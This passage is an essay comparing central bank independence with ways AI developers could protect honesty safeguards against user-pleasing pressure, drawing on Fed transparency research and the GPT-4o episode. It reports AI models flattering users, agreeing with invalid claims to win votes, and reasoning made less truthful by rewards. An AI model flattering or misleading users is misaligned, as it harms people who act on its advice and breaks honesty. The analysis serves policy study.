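### Tenure for the safeguards

If the model can't have tenure, the honesty safeguards on its training might still be protected. These could include a limit on the weight given to user ratings, a sycophancy test that every release must pass, or a penalty for siding with mistaken users. The Supreme Court's ruling in Cook's case suggests how to protect a safeguard without making it permanent. Before weakening one, the developer would have to state the change and the reasons for it in writing, and let people outside the team proposing it reply with evidence. The safeguard would stay in force until the review ended, as Cook has stayed in office during her case.

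The developer would also need to define good cause. Higher user ratings without the safeguard should not count, because the safeguard exists to resist that pressure. Evidence that it makes the advice worse should count. Ma and colleagues found that training a model to resist pressure sometimes made it much worse at correcting its own mistakes. A developer that found such an effect would have good cause to change the training, and the rules should allow it, just as a central bank's rules should allow the removal of an incompetent governor.

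A developer should need a review to loosen a safeguard, but not to tighten one or to withdraw a faulty model. A numerical trigger would leave less room for argument about what counts as loosening. For example, any increase in the weight on user ratings could require a review, even if the team considered it harmless.

Such a rule might have helped with GPT-4o. Someone at OpenAI would have had to justify in writing the use of user ratings and respond to the expert testers' unease. But the rule might also have failed, because the reviewers had no sycophancy test to consult and could easily have approved a change that looked beneficial on its own.

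Developers could take a further precaution from the Fed's staggered terms. Governors' terms end at different times, so one president can't easily replace the whole board at once. A developer could likewise avoid changing its reward, its tests and its AI judge in the same update. It could then see what a new reward did by using the existing tests and judge, whereas if all three changed, higher scores might mean only that the new judge was more lenient. This would slow progress, so developers might reserve it for changes that affect personal advice.

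Procedure can also become a formality. The White House committee offers Cook notice and a hearing, as the Supreme Court required, but its members all owe their positions to the president who wants to fire her. A developer could similarly ask three executives whose bonuses depend on user numbers to review proposals to give ratings more weight. They might write careful reasons and still approve every proposal. To prevent this, the developer would have to be unable to pick reviewers for a particular case or dismiss them for their answer. The harder problem is who could hold the developer to that rule.

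## What should be made public, and what does publicity spoil?

A developer's reviewers will find it harder to approve every proposal without scrutiny if outsiders can read what they approved. Many central banks have become much more open since the mid-1990s, partly for similar reasons. But being watched also changes how people behave, sometimes for the worse.

A central bank can be open about its goals, its results, its reasons and its deliberation. The goal might be 2% inflation, and the results are what then happens to prices and jobs. The bank gives its reasons in statements, forecasts and press conferences. Banks have differed most in how open they are about deliberation, which is what officials say to each other before they vote. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) reports that in 2014 the Fed published minutes of its meetings and, after a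 delay, full transcripts, while the Bank of England published only minutes and the European Central Bank published neither.

### Seeing the advice and seeing how it turned out

*The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) presents a model in which seeing the consequences of an expert's action helps, but seeing the action itself can make the expert perform worse.

His numerical example is abstract, but it fits an adviser who must say whether a business plan has a hidden flaw. Half of all plans have one. Half of all advisers are good, but nobody knows which, not even the advisers. A good adviser always notices a real flaw but also imagines one in half of the sound plans, while a bad adviser guesses.

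If the client eventually learns whether the advice was right, but not what it was, the adviser does best by reporting honestly. Good advisers are right 75% of the time and bad ones 50%, so the average accuracy is 62.5%.

Now suppose the client also sees the advice and expects it to be honest. If the plan was sound, the client learns nothing about the adviser, who still has a 50% chance of being good. If the plan was flawed, an adviser who reported the flaw has a 67% chance of being good, and one who missed it is certainly bad. Reporting a flaw never hurts the adviser's reputation and sometimes helps it, so every adviser has a reason to report one even when the plan looks sound, and advisers stop reporting honestly. The advice is then right only half the time, and the client can no longer tell good advisers from bad.

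Even in this model, openness about actions can help the client. If good advisers imagined flaws in no more than a quarter of sound plans, a false alarm would damage an adviser's reputation enough to keep the advice honest, and the client would gain from seeing that advice.

In Prat's model, experts say what a capable expert would probably say, which may not be what the client hopes to hear. An AI assistant that did the same could become too harsh if its judges expect capable experts to find fault, or too soothing if they expect them to stay calm.

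In the model, only the fear of failure deters conformity, so disclosing actions becomes safer as people become more likely to see the results. Prat concludes that a decision should not become public before its consequences do, and notes that Sweden, despite its strong freedom of information law, gives citizens no right to information about a public decision until officials carry it out.

With AI advice the order is reversed, and the user reads the advice long before she learns how it turned out. A developer can't hide the advice from her, but it can avoid treating her first reaction as the result. A public ranking based on users' votes makes the problem worse by turning those first reactions into a score that every developer wants to improve.

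Fox and Van Weelden's *Costly transparency* shows that judging experts by results can also do harm when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose a mole has a 10% chance of being cancerous. An adviser who wants to be right as often as possible will call it harmless. But missing a cancer is far worse than making a needless appointment, so the better advice is to see a doctor. Anyone who publishes an assistant's accuracy should therefore weight its errors by the harm they do.

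### The transcripts of 1993

From the 1970s, Fed staff taped the meetings of the committee that sets interest rates, to help them write the minutes. They later recorded over the tapes, but first they typed out almost every word and kept a copy. Most members believed the tapes were simply erased and learned of the transcripts only in October 1993, while Congress was pressing the Fed to be more open. Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, warned that publication could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones.

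Economists could now compare what officials said when they thought their words were private with what they said when they knew the public would read them. *Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) was the first paper to make this comparison. In the meetings it covers, from 1989 to 1997, Greenspan proposed an interest rate, the others responded, and then the committee voted. After 1993, members were less likely to disagree aloud with his proposal, even allowing for economic conditions. Their formal votes, which the Fed had published all along, did not change, as Meade and Stasavage had expected.

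Official votes are a poor guide to what committee members think, because many object in private and then vote with the majority. Meade (2005) cites a study of the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, which found that justices dissented in 40% of their private votes but only 9% of official decisions.

Hansen and colleagues looked at how members talked as well as whether they agreed. They counted words, questions and numbers, and used a program to sort the vocabulary into 40 topics. They also separated the discussion of the economy, for which members prepare over several weeks, from the discussion of interest rates, where members react to the chair's proposal.

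| Average change per member after 1993 | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of interest rates |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +10% | +30% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −16% |
| Questions | No clear change | −29% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% |

Members spoke at greater length and cited more data, but they engaged less with each other. Publicity may not explain all of this, because economic conditions also changed and the Fed began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed some short interruptions.

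Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newcomers with members who had about 20 more years at the Fed. Newcomers still have a reputation to make, so they should respond more strongly to publicity. When discussing the economy, newcomers increased their use of numbers more than veterans did and raised a wider range of topics, which suggests that they prepared more. When discussing interest rates, they cut back on questions more than veterans did, kept to fewer topics and became more likely to go along with Greenspan. The evidence for this last change is weaker, because the researchers predicted disagreement from the topics a member discussed. When they used Meade and Stasavage's direct record of spoken disagreement, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

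To find out whether preparation or conformity mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how closely the topics one member raised at a meeting matched those others raised at the next. Newcomers' influence on Greenspan rose by 1.6% to 12.4% relative to veterans', depending on the measure of similarity. They conclude that the gain from preparation was at least as important as the loss from conformity. But an influential topic isn't necessarily the right one to discuss, so this doesn't show that the Fed set interest rates any better.

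In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) use a statistical model of 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 to estimate that publicity made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, though less likely in booms. The main reason was that members suppressed their personal leanings towards high or low rates to look competent and unbiased. However, nobody can observe the right interest rate, so the researchers had to infer it, and their result depends on the model's assumptions.

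They also found that publicity affected the Fed's governors and the presidents of its regional banks differently. Governors had disagreed with the chair about 29% of the time, and that rate fell by roughly 10 percentage points. Presidents' disagreement fell much less, but their recommendations began to follow unemployment in their own regions. When regional unemployment was three points below the national rate, the typical president wanted an interest rate 0.14 points higher than the one the Fed adopted, and when it was just over three points above, 0.14 points lower. No consistent pattern of this kind appeared before 1993. The presidents may have been passing on useful local knowledge, but they may also have started speaking to the public in their regions.

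### The Fed says less

Kevin Warsh has reversed some of the Fed's openness. In June 2026, at his first meeting as chairman, the Fed cut its statement to 130 words from 341 in April, according to Axios' *Fed leaves rates steady in Warsh's first meeting*. The new statement contained no hints about future interest rates, known as forward guidance. Warsh also declined to publish his own forecast of rates and set up a task force to review the Fed's communications by the end of the year.

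A public forecast of your own decisions is hard to abandon, which is one argument for saying less. Axios' *The Warsh Fed's new approach* reports that the Fed was probably late to fight the inflation of 2021 and 2022 because it had become bound by its guidance that rates would stay low.

Warsh also thinks investors rely too much on the Fed. He calls market prices probably the most important source of information for central bankers, but the Fed can't learn much from prices if investors are only repeating what it told them. This resembles Prendergast's yes-man problem, with investors as the employees.

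One argument against dropping forward guidance is that borrowing may become more expensive. *New Fed Chair Kevin Warsh’s decision to drop forward guidance* (Rugaber, 2026) quotes investment strategist George Pearkes, who says guidance has kept markets calmer and borrowing cheaper. He thinks mortgage rates might be a quarter of a point higher without it. Axios' *Fed leaves rates steady, with internal dissent* reported that markets put the chance of a rate rise at about one in three before the July meeting, the most uncertainty before a Fed decision in years. The Fed left rates unchanged, with three members voting for a rise. Warsh accepted that the lack of guidance may have contributed to a recent increase in borrowing costs.

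Less guidance from the chair may also give other officials more influence. Campbell (2026) found in *Warsh's push to pare back Fed communications has real limits* that these officials have spoken increasingly often over the past few decades. Pearkes expects investors to follow them more closely.

Warsh has kept the Fed's goal, and in July he firmly restated the 2% target. He cut back mostly on forecasts and explanations. Dropping forecasts may well make it easier for the Fed to change its mind, but shorter explanations make it harder to hold the Fed to account. When it paused in October, outsiders had less information for judging whether politics played a part.

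David Andolfatto, an economist who agrees with Warsh about forward guidance, suggests replacing it with a contingency plan that explains how the Fed would respond to different events. An AI developer that announces a release date gives itself a reason to ignore a tester's late doubts. It could instead publish a contingency plan, such as a commitment to delay any model that fails a sycophancy test, which would give it a reason to listen to those doubts.

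### What AI developers disclose now

Developers are most open about their goals. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents on how their assistants should behave. They also publish some results, such as OpenAI's scores for how well its models follow its Model Spec and Anthropic's figures for sycophancy in personal guidance. Since 2025 both companies have included sycophancy tests in some of their system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. OpenAI explained its decisions at length after the GPT-4o episode.

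They say much less about what training rewards. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4o's reward included users' ratings, but not how much weight those ratings had, and no major developer routinely publishes such weights. Meta's researchers did give the exact weights on heart reactions, but in a research paper about an experiment.

The law does little to fill this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on new frontier models, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so they don't cover ordinary flattery.

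The European Union's AI Act comes closer. Most developers of general-purpose models must keep a record of how they trained a model and what they designed it to optimize, but they have to show it only to regulators, on request. They must also publish a summary of their training data, which should say whether they used data from users' interactions. Neither rule requires developers to tell users how much an assistant's training rewarded pleasing users.

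### What they could usefully add

Publishing the weight on user approval would help outsiders notice when it rises, but they could mistake a small weight for a small influence. Suppose ratings have a weight of 10% in the reward and everything else has 90%. If one answer scores 10 points higher than another on ratings and 1 point lower on everything else, it gains 1 point of reward from ratings and loses 0.9 from everything else, so it gets the higher reward.

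It would be more informative to disclose how user ratings change the assistant's behavior. The developer could train one copy with the ratings and another without them, then publish both copies' results on the same sycophancy tests. Meta's researchers made this kind of comparison for heart reactions, but didn't include a sycophancy test. Full training runs are expensive, so a developer might do this only when it changed the weight given to the ratings.

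Telling users exactly which reactions count also has a drawback, because people who dislike an accurate answer about a vaccine or a politician could organize to give it thousands of thumbs-down ratings. Such a campaign would achieve less if ratings had less weight.

Sycophancy test results are useful only if the developer hasn't trained its assistant on the questions. The developer could publish its method and results immediately, and release the questions only after it stops using them. The Fed's five-year delay in releasing meeting transcripts would be too long here, because most models would be retired before anyone could learn much from the questions.

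Accounts of failures are valuable because they can reveal mistakes that no test was designed to find. But a developer that chooses to publish one attracts criticism that a more secretive competitor avoids. A fixed trigger for publication, like the one for the Bank of England's open letters, would help because publishing an account would no longer look like an unusual confession.

Developers should be more careful about publishing their internal arguments. If the testers who had doubts about GPT-4o had expected journalists to read their comments, they might have kept quiet, as Greenspan feared Fed officials would. Or they might have run a proper test before commenting, just as the Fed's newcomers seem to have prepared more. The evidence from 1993 supports both possibilities.

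Staff can also move a sensitive discussion somewhere that leaves no record. Hansen and colleagues quote a former governor who recalled that Greenspan used to visit governors individually in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Such private talks probably don't explain the results from 1993, which became stronger when the researchers left governors out. But a developer's employees could easily agree to discuss their doubts by telephone. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the decision, the reasons and the number of objections immediately, and let only an auditor see who said what.

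Many assistants also write out their reasoning before they answer, and rewarding a model for how that reasoning looks can make it less truthful.

### Who else is watching?

The case of the regional bank presidents shows that disclosure can bring in a new audience with its own wishes. The same could happen if a developer published its assistant's verdicts on 500 disputed political claims. Every party would count the verdicts in its favor. The developer would then be tempted to balance the totals regardless of the evidence on each claim, which would mean pandering to politicians instead of users.

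The developer could instead publish how often the assistant's verdict changes when only the user's stated party changes. A rate of 3% is better than 8% for everyone, and no party can tell from the rate whether the assistant took its side. Overall average rates of unwarranted agreement and needless contradiction have the same advantage, as do comparisons between copies of the assistant trained with and without user ratings. These measures let outsiders judge the assistant's honesty without showing any group which answers to complain about.

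But averages can miss harm to a few vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues found. So someone who doesn't work for the developer needs to read individual answers, including those to the users most likely to want flattery. That reader should not publish the answers one by one, and should not depend on the developer for their job.

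## What stops the developer itself from giving way?

An outsider can review private conversations only if the developer gives her access. The developer also writes the model specification, sets the training reward and chooses who judges the answers, so it can undo almost any protection it adopts. Economists noticed the same weakness in central bank independence in the 1990s. If the public can't trust politicians to keep inflation low, it has no obvious reason to trust them to leave the central bank alone.

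### Moving the temptation

McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, argued that contracts like Walsh's "merely relocate" the temptation to inflate. Such a contract fines a central banker for inflation, but the government has to collect the fine, and the government is the one that wants the inflation. McCallum also doubted that a central bank always needs a contract, since it could see that giving in every year brings inflation without extra output, and stop giving in.

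Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, worked out what happens when the government can change the banker's penalty at a cost. The government announces a penalty tᵃ for each point of inflation, people sign their wage agreements, and then the government sets the actual penalty t. Changing it costs the government ½φ(t − tᵃ)², so φ measures how painful it is to go back on the announcement. Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, a reply with the same main title, sets out the algebra. In the notation used here, it gives:

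t = tᵃ × φ(1 + λ) / (1 + φ(1 + λ))

π = λk / (1 + φ(1 + λ)²)

With λ = 0.5, k = 4 and φ = 1, the government announces a penalty of about 2.3 and later cuts it to about 1.4. Everyone expects the cut, and inflation settles at 0.6%, well below the 2% without delegation. If φ is 10, inflation falls to about 0.1%, but it reaches zero only if φ is infinite, which would make the penalty impossible to change.

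Costs of reversal can even backfire when the government and the public deal with each other year after year. Suppose the public punishes a broken promise by expecting inflation for the next year. Without delegation, the government keeps a promise of zero inflation if it gives next year's losses at least 67% as much weight as this year's. With delegation and φ = 1, the minimum rises to 87%. Delegation makes losing the public's trust less harmful, so the government has less reason to keep its promise.

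Rotondi answers that Jensen left out the central banker's reputation. If the banker is known for low inflation, the government has less to gain from changing the terms, so high but finite costs can be enough. Rotondi also quotes Persson and Tabellini, who point out that the cost only has to be high while existing wage agreements last. If those agreements last two years and changing the central bank's law takes three, the government can't surprise anyone.

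Delay could protect an AI safeguard in the same way. If a growth target runs for three months and removing the safeguard takes six, removing it won't help anyone meet that target. But a patient developer could still wait out the delay, because new users bring new approval every day and nothing expires the way a wage agreement does.

### Who else has to agree?

Delay usually comes from needing other people's consent. In *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*, Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) reply to McCallum that political institutions can make renegotiating a central bank's independence slow, unrewarding or impossible. Their example of credible delegation is the European Central Bank, whose independence rests on a treaty that no single government can rewrite.

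Keefer and Stasavage tested a similar idea in *The Limits of Delegation* (2003). They found that where several political actors could each block a change, delegation did more for credibility and governments replaced central bank governors for political reasons less often. The effect was stronger when those actors disagreed. Lisa Cook's case fits this finding, since the president who wanted to remove her also needed the courts to agree.

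When several people must approve a change, whether they judge independently matters as much as how many there are. If three people judge independently and each would accept a bad change half the time, all three will accept it one time in eight. If they always think alike, they will accept it half the time, just as one person would. A chief executive, a board and a group of investors who all gain from rapid growth may be closer to one check than three.

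Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that even a good law fails unless some organized group will defend it when interest rates rise. He thought that for central banks this group was the financial sector, which dislikes inflation and talks to officials constantly. He scored 17 rich countries on conditions that should help bankers oppose inflation. A country scored higher if, for example, its banks could also sell securities or insurance, or if it had a federal government, and lower if many parties divided its parliament.

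Countries with higher scores had more independent central banks and lower inflation. Each one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with annual inflation 1.3 percentage points lower. Once Posen controlled for the score, legal independence did not significantly help explain inflation. But the score doesn't measure actual lobbying, and federal countries may have low inflation for other reasons. Rotondi notes that the economist Alberto Alesina disputed the findings.

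Honest AI advice has no obvious equivalent of the bankers. People who act on flattery often don't know it harmed them, and the woman with the coffee shop is unlikely to start a campaign nineteen months later. Hospitals and banks that pay for AI assistants lose money when the answers are wrong, so they might defend accuracy. But they mainly need accuracy in their own work, and may not care what the same model tells someone about a quarrel with her sister.

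People who have built habits or friendships around a flattering model could oppose its replacement. Posen made a similar observation about banks, which adapt to inflation where it has been very high for a long time and probably come to support it. He gave Brazil as the best example.

### The return of GPT-4o

OpenAI met such opposition in August 2025. On the 7th it released GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in ChatGPT. *Introducing GPT‑5* (OpenAI, 2025) described the new model as "less effusively agreeable". In tests designed to provoke sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. The company acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can lower user satisfaction.

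Many users were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose author said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression, and had a warmth that "felt... human". *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that complaints filled the thread when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took questions on Reddit. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

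Altman wrote that OpenAI had "for sure underestimated" how much people cared about some of GPT-4o's qualities, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*. He also promised plenty of notice before permanently removing the model. Futurism's *To the Curb* quotes him promising a GPT-5 that would feel warmer but "not as annoying (to most users) as GPT-4o".

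OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5 that month. In a post quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*, the company said it had added small touches such as "Good question" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. It later wrote a test for emotional reliance, where higher scores are better. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports scores of 0.507 for the 15 August version of GPT-5 and 0.976 for the 3 October version. The comparison leaves out the original GPT-5, so the warmer manner may have had nothing to do with the low score. But OpenAI released the August version before it had written the test that revealed the problem.

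OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that their feedback had "directly shaped" the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered controls for warmth and enthusiasm. If the company counted all its users, that figure understates people's attachment, because free users couldn't choose GPT-4o. Users protested again. Fortune (2026) reported that a host of a live podcast with Altman said thousands of messages about the model were coming in. OpenAI went ahead this time, although business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o inside customized chatbots until 3 April (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

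OpenAI kept GPT-5 as the default throughout, and the GPT-4o it restored was not the version it had withdrawn in April, so it would be unfair to call the restoration a simple surrender to flattery. Some customers said they needed time to move their creative work to a new model, and helping them was reasonable. Making an assistant warmer also isn't sycophantic if its verdicts stay the same.

Still, customer demand led OpenAI to resume selling a model it considered more effusive. By the time it refused such demands, few people were using the model and its replacements had become warmer, so refusing was much easier. Outsiders also couldn't verify the company's claim that the August changes had not increased sycophancy.

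A central bank that raised interest rates and reversed the decision within days would lose credibility. A company that brings back a popular product looks responsive, and companies often should respond to their customers in this way. But an AI assistant's manner and its honesty come in the same product, so a developer that gives way to users on one can easily give way on the other.

### What approval is worth to a developer

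Masciandaro (2020), in *What Bird Is That?*, models a lawmaker who designs a central bank and also wants re-election. The lawmaker weighs the effort of designing it well against the political reward, and so may build a weaker institution than the public needs, even while sincerely wanting to please voters. Masciandaro assumes that lawmakers don't know who will govern later, which makes it easier for them to bind future governments. A developer, by contrast, knows that its own product teams will have to follow the rules it writes.

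Those teams often have targets. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, had told employees in October that the safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The Model Spec's ban on pursuing revenue applies to the assistant, so it doesn't stop managers from choosing the version that brings more people back.

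User preferences also shape the product in ways that have little to do with the training reward. ChatGPT's router, which decides which model answers a question, learns partly from how often users prefer each response, according to OpenAI. The company's release notes describe smaller adjustments, such as shortening the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a question in January 2026 because users preferred faster replies. In March, OpenAI reduced what it considered unnecessary caveats, in an update that it said directly reflected user feedback. But a user excited about opening a coffee shop may see a warning about the rent as unnecessary. Two weeks after that update, OpenAI cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…", so not every change makes an assistant more tempting to use.

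In January 2026 OpenAI also announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid plans. It promised that advertisements would not influence answers and said it did not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. Even if both statements hold, advertising can bring in more money the longer people use ChatGPT. A $20 monthly subscription, by contrast, brings in the same amount whether the subscriber sends ten messages or a thousand, and a thousand cost more to answer. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would stay free of advertising, but it still needs its subscribers to renew.

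Public leaderboards also give a company a reason to please voters, even if it never trains on their votes, because a high rank helps it attract customers and investors. Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of its users, who favoured agreement even on invalid claims about morals and relationships. In April 2025 Meta reached second place there with an experimental version of Llama 4 "optimized for conversationality", which was different from the version it released to the public.

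### Leaving an assistant is easier than leaving a currency

A Turkish saver who distrusted the lira could buy dollars or gold, but she still had to pay most of her bills in lira. Someone who dislikes an AI assistant's answer can switch to a competitor's assistant in a minute. Central banks therefore have time to let an unpopular policy work, while a developer can lose the user before the assistant's advice proves right.

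Even a small monthly loss of users adds up. If honesty makes an extra 2% of the remaining users leave each month, the developer has lost 22% of its users after a year and 38% after two. Users find it harder to leave an assistant that remembers them, so its developer loses fewer of them by being honest, but also fewer by giving bad advice.

Suppose two developers each earn $10 million a month when both are honest. If only one flatters its users, it earns $13 million and the honest one earns $6 million. If both flatter, each earns $9 million, because some people stop trusting AI advice. Whatever the other does, each developer earns more by flattering, yet both earn more when both are honest than when both flatter. A rule that binds both developers could solve this problem, which neither can solve alone.

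Competition would help keep a developer honest if users could recognize honest advice and wanted it. An honest developer would then gain customers, whereas people with a politically controlled central bank can't switch to a better one. This may already happen in programming, where customers can test the code by running it. It is less likely in personal advice, because people tend to rate flattering answers higher.

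### Who could undo an outside constraint?

The simplest constraint would be to keep product metrics out of training decisions. The team that sets the reward would not see retention figures, and its bonuses would not depend on them. Alone, this protection is weak, because a chief executive could end it with one email, with almost no consequences if outsiders didn't know about it. Publishing the rule would make a reversal more embarrassing. Putting it in contracts with large business customers would be stronger, because those customers could sue or leave if the developer broke it.

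Even then, the developer could keep the rule but replace the people who apply it. Ioannidou, Kokas and colleagues (2024) found in *(In)dependent Central Banks* that appointments of central bank governors have become more politically motivated since the 1980s, especially after major reforms meant to insulate the banks. Rotondi also cites Obstfeld and Rogoff's warning that a government could secretly compensate a central banker for the contract's penalties. An AI company may not need a secret deal to influence its training team, because employees who own shares already gain when the number of users grows.

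A developer can give the decision to a board or trust whose members don't share in the profits. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of its business and can remove them. When the company restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained a commitment that directors would put its mission ahead of shareholders' profits on safety and security questions. OpenAI would risk a fight with both states if it broke this commitment, but it could more easily argue that ordinary flattery is not a safety question and so isn't covered.

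Anthropic has a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. Undoing the arrangement would take wide agreement among shareholders, but they all profit if the company grows.

Formal powers can also fail, as Posen argued, when no organized group backs the people who hold them. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, as it had the right to do. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and within five days the board had agreed to take him back. The dispute was not about flattery, but the directors lacked the organized support that their opponents had.

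Independent auditors could check a developer's claim that a warmer model is no more sycophantic. In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They asked the companies to let outside auditors test models before release and publish the findings without the companies' approval. If the developer chooses and pays the auditor, it can undo this check by hiring a more lenient one the next year. That would be much harder if someone else chose the auditor for a fixed term of several years. The developer could still refuse to give the auditor access, so the penalty for refusing would have to be worse than the embarrassment of a bad report.

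A duty of loyalty would go further. Trustees and lawyers must already put their clients' interests ahead of their own, and a legislature could require the same of companies whose assistants give personal advice. A developer could still give wrong advice without breaking the law, but it could not knowingly make its advice worse to keep people subscribing. The legislature could repeal the duty, but that would take a public vote and probably a lot of lobbying. A developer might try the easier route of having users waive the duty in its terms of service, so the law would have to forbid such waivers.

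Such a duty would be hard to enforce. The woman with the coffee shop would have to show that the assistant flattered her because of something the developer did for its own gain, and the evidence would be in the developer's training records. Disclosure rules would help her only if they covered those records. Developers might also try to avoid liability by making their assistants discourage every risky plan, which would not serve users well.

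Regulators can demand records that users can't. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots and make money from users' engagement. In January 2026 Kentucky's attorney general sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to children. These actions mostly concern children and people in severe distress. It is much less clear that existing consumer law covers an assistant that merely overpraises a business plan.

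Officials can also drop cases. A new attorney general may have other priorities, and a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling lets a president dismiss federal trade commissioners at will. Congress could override state AI laws, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court. Enforcement by many states is more durable because a developer would have to satisfy dozens of officials from both parties. Keefer and Stasavage found a similar condition helpful for central banks.

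But most state attorneys general are elected, so relying on them brings back the pressure that central bank independence was meant to limit. An official with the power to punish flattery could also threaten a developer whose assistant gives unwelcome answers about immigration or the official's own record. The law could reduce this danger by penalizing a developer when its assistant's verdicts change too often with the user's opinion. It could also deny officials the power to decide which verdicts are right.

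## When should users' approval still count?

Rules strong enough to stop a developer from giving in to its users would also let it ignore them when they are right. Critics have long made a similar complaint about central banks, which cannot be voted out and can refuse the public's sensible demands as well as its foolish ones.

### Who elected the central bank?

*In Defense of Central Bank Independence against its Enthusiasts* (González-Páramo, 2024) contrasts an objection by the economist Milton Friedman with a reply by Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England. Friedman thought a democracy should not tolerate so much power in an institution outside democratic control. He wanted a law that fixed the growth of the money supply, and later suggested that a computer could replace the Fed. Tucker answers that politicians who control money can use unexpected inflation to reduce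 the value of people's savings, which amounts to a tax nobody voted for. In his view, independence protects the legislature's right to decide taxes.

Alan Blinder, the Fed's vice chairman from 1994 to 1996, used to defend its independence by saying that monetary policy is technical, works slowly, and brings pain before benefit. In *Is Government Too Political?* (1997), he admits to a "nasty little thought" that these points apply equally to tax policy, which elected politicians control. He suggested that an independent body might design the details of the tax system, with Congress setting its aims.

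In most big decisions in a person's life, such as choosing a career or ending a marriage, an expert may know more than the person deciding, and the pain often comes years before the benefit. If that were enough to take a decision away from people, they would have few important decisions left.

Tucker sets stricter conditions in his book *Unelected Power*. As Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* explains, he doesn't think the need for expertise justifies independence, because experts can advise politicians and leave the decision to them. He thinks a legislature should delegate only after wide public debate, and only if it can state the goal, people's preferences are reasonably stable, and politicians would struggle to keep their own promises. The agency also shouldn't have to make big choices about society's values or who gains and who loses.

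An AI assistant already has the advisory role that Tucker would give to most experts. The democratic objection would apply only if the assistant refused to help someone open her coffee shop, or adjusted its figures to discourage her.

But part of the objection applies more strongly to AI developers than to central banks. In *Central Banking in a Democracy*, Blinder (1996) argues that the Fed is compatible with democracy because Congress gave it its powers and goals, presidents choose its governors, and Congress can reverse its decisions. Voters have no such control over ChatGPT or Claude. *On the Impossibility of Central Bank Independence* argues that a bank insulated from politicians still faces other pressures, especially from the financial sector. Similarly, a developer that stopped listening to its users would answer mainly to its owners and staff. Ratings are a crude way to influence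 an assistant, but the only other option most users have is to leave.

### Which decisions suit officials?

Central banks have trouble meeting Tucker's condition about gains and losses. When they raise rates, people with variable-rate mortgages pay more and savers earn more. After the 2008 financial crisis, central banks bought huge amounts of government bonds to hold down long-term interest rates. Wachtel and Blejer, in *A fresh look at central bank independence*, say this made rich owners of financial assets richer, while poorer savers with bank deposits got almost nothing. *Independent Agencies, Distribution, and Legitimacy* points out that enforcing Tucker's condition strictly would mean ending central bank independence. The letter calls that outcome just as undesirable as leaving these effects unchecked, and recommends looking for other ways to limit them.

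*Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (Alesina and Tabellini, 2007) models which tasks suit officials. In the model, results depend on ability, effort and luck. An official wants to look as able as possible to professional peers, so every improvement in results helps, whereas a politician gains nothing from results better than re-election requires.

Suppose effort a costs ½a², luck has a standard deviation of 1, and ability has a standard deviation of s. The model then gives:

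Official's effort = s² / (s² + 1)

Politician's effort ≈ 0.4 / √(s² + 1)

If people differ little in ability (s = 0.5), the politician makes more effort than the official (0.36 against 0.20). If they differ a lot (s = 2), the official makes more effort (0.80 against the politician's 0.18). This is because good results are better evidence of ability when ability varies more, so the official has more to gain from them, while the politician's re-election depends less on effort. Officials are therefore better suited to difficult technical tasks, where ability differs a lot.

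Dividing something among voters is different. A politician who has a cake to share among three voters and needs two votes gives two of them half each and the third nothing. An official told to be fair gives everyone a third. Voters who dislike risk prefer the fair official, but they may prefer the politician to an official who divides the cake arbitrarily. An earlier version of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* adds that politicians do better when flexibility is valuable and nobody can be sure in advance what the public will want.

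An assistant trained on average ratings may favour the majority of its users, as a politician may favour the majority of voters. If two-thirds of users like brief reassurance and one-third want all the figures, reassuring everyone could earn the highest average rating. Letting each user choose would serve both groups better. Uncertainty about what users want is another reason to let them choose, because an assistant may know more than a user about commercial rents but can only guess how much she would mind her business failing.

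### When the experts were wrong

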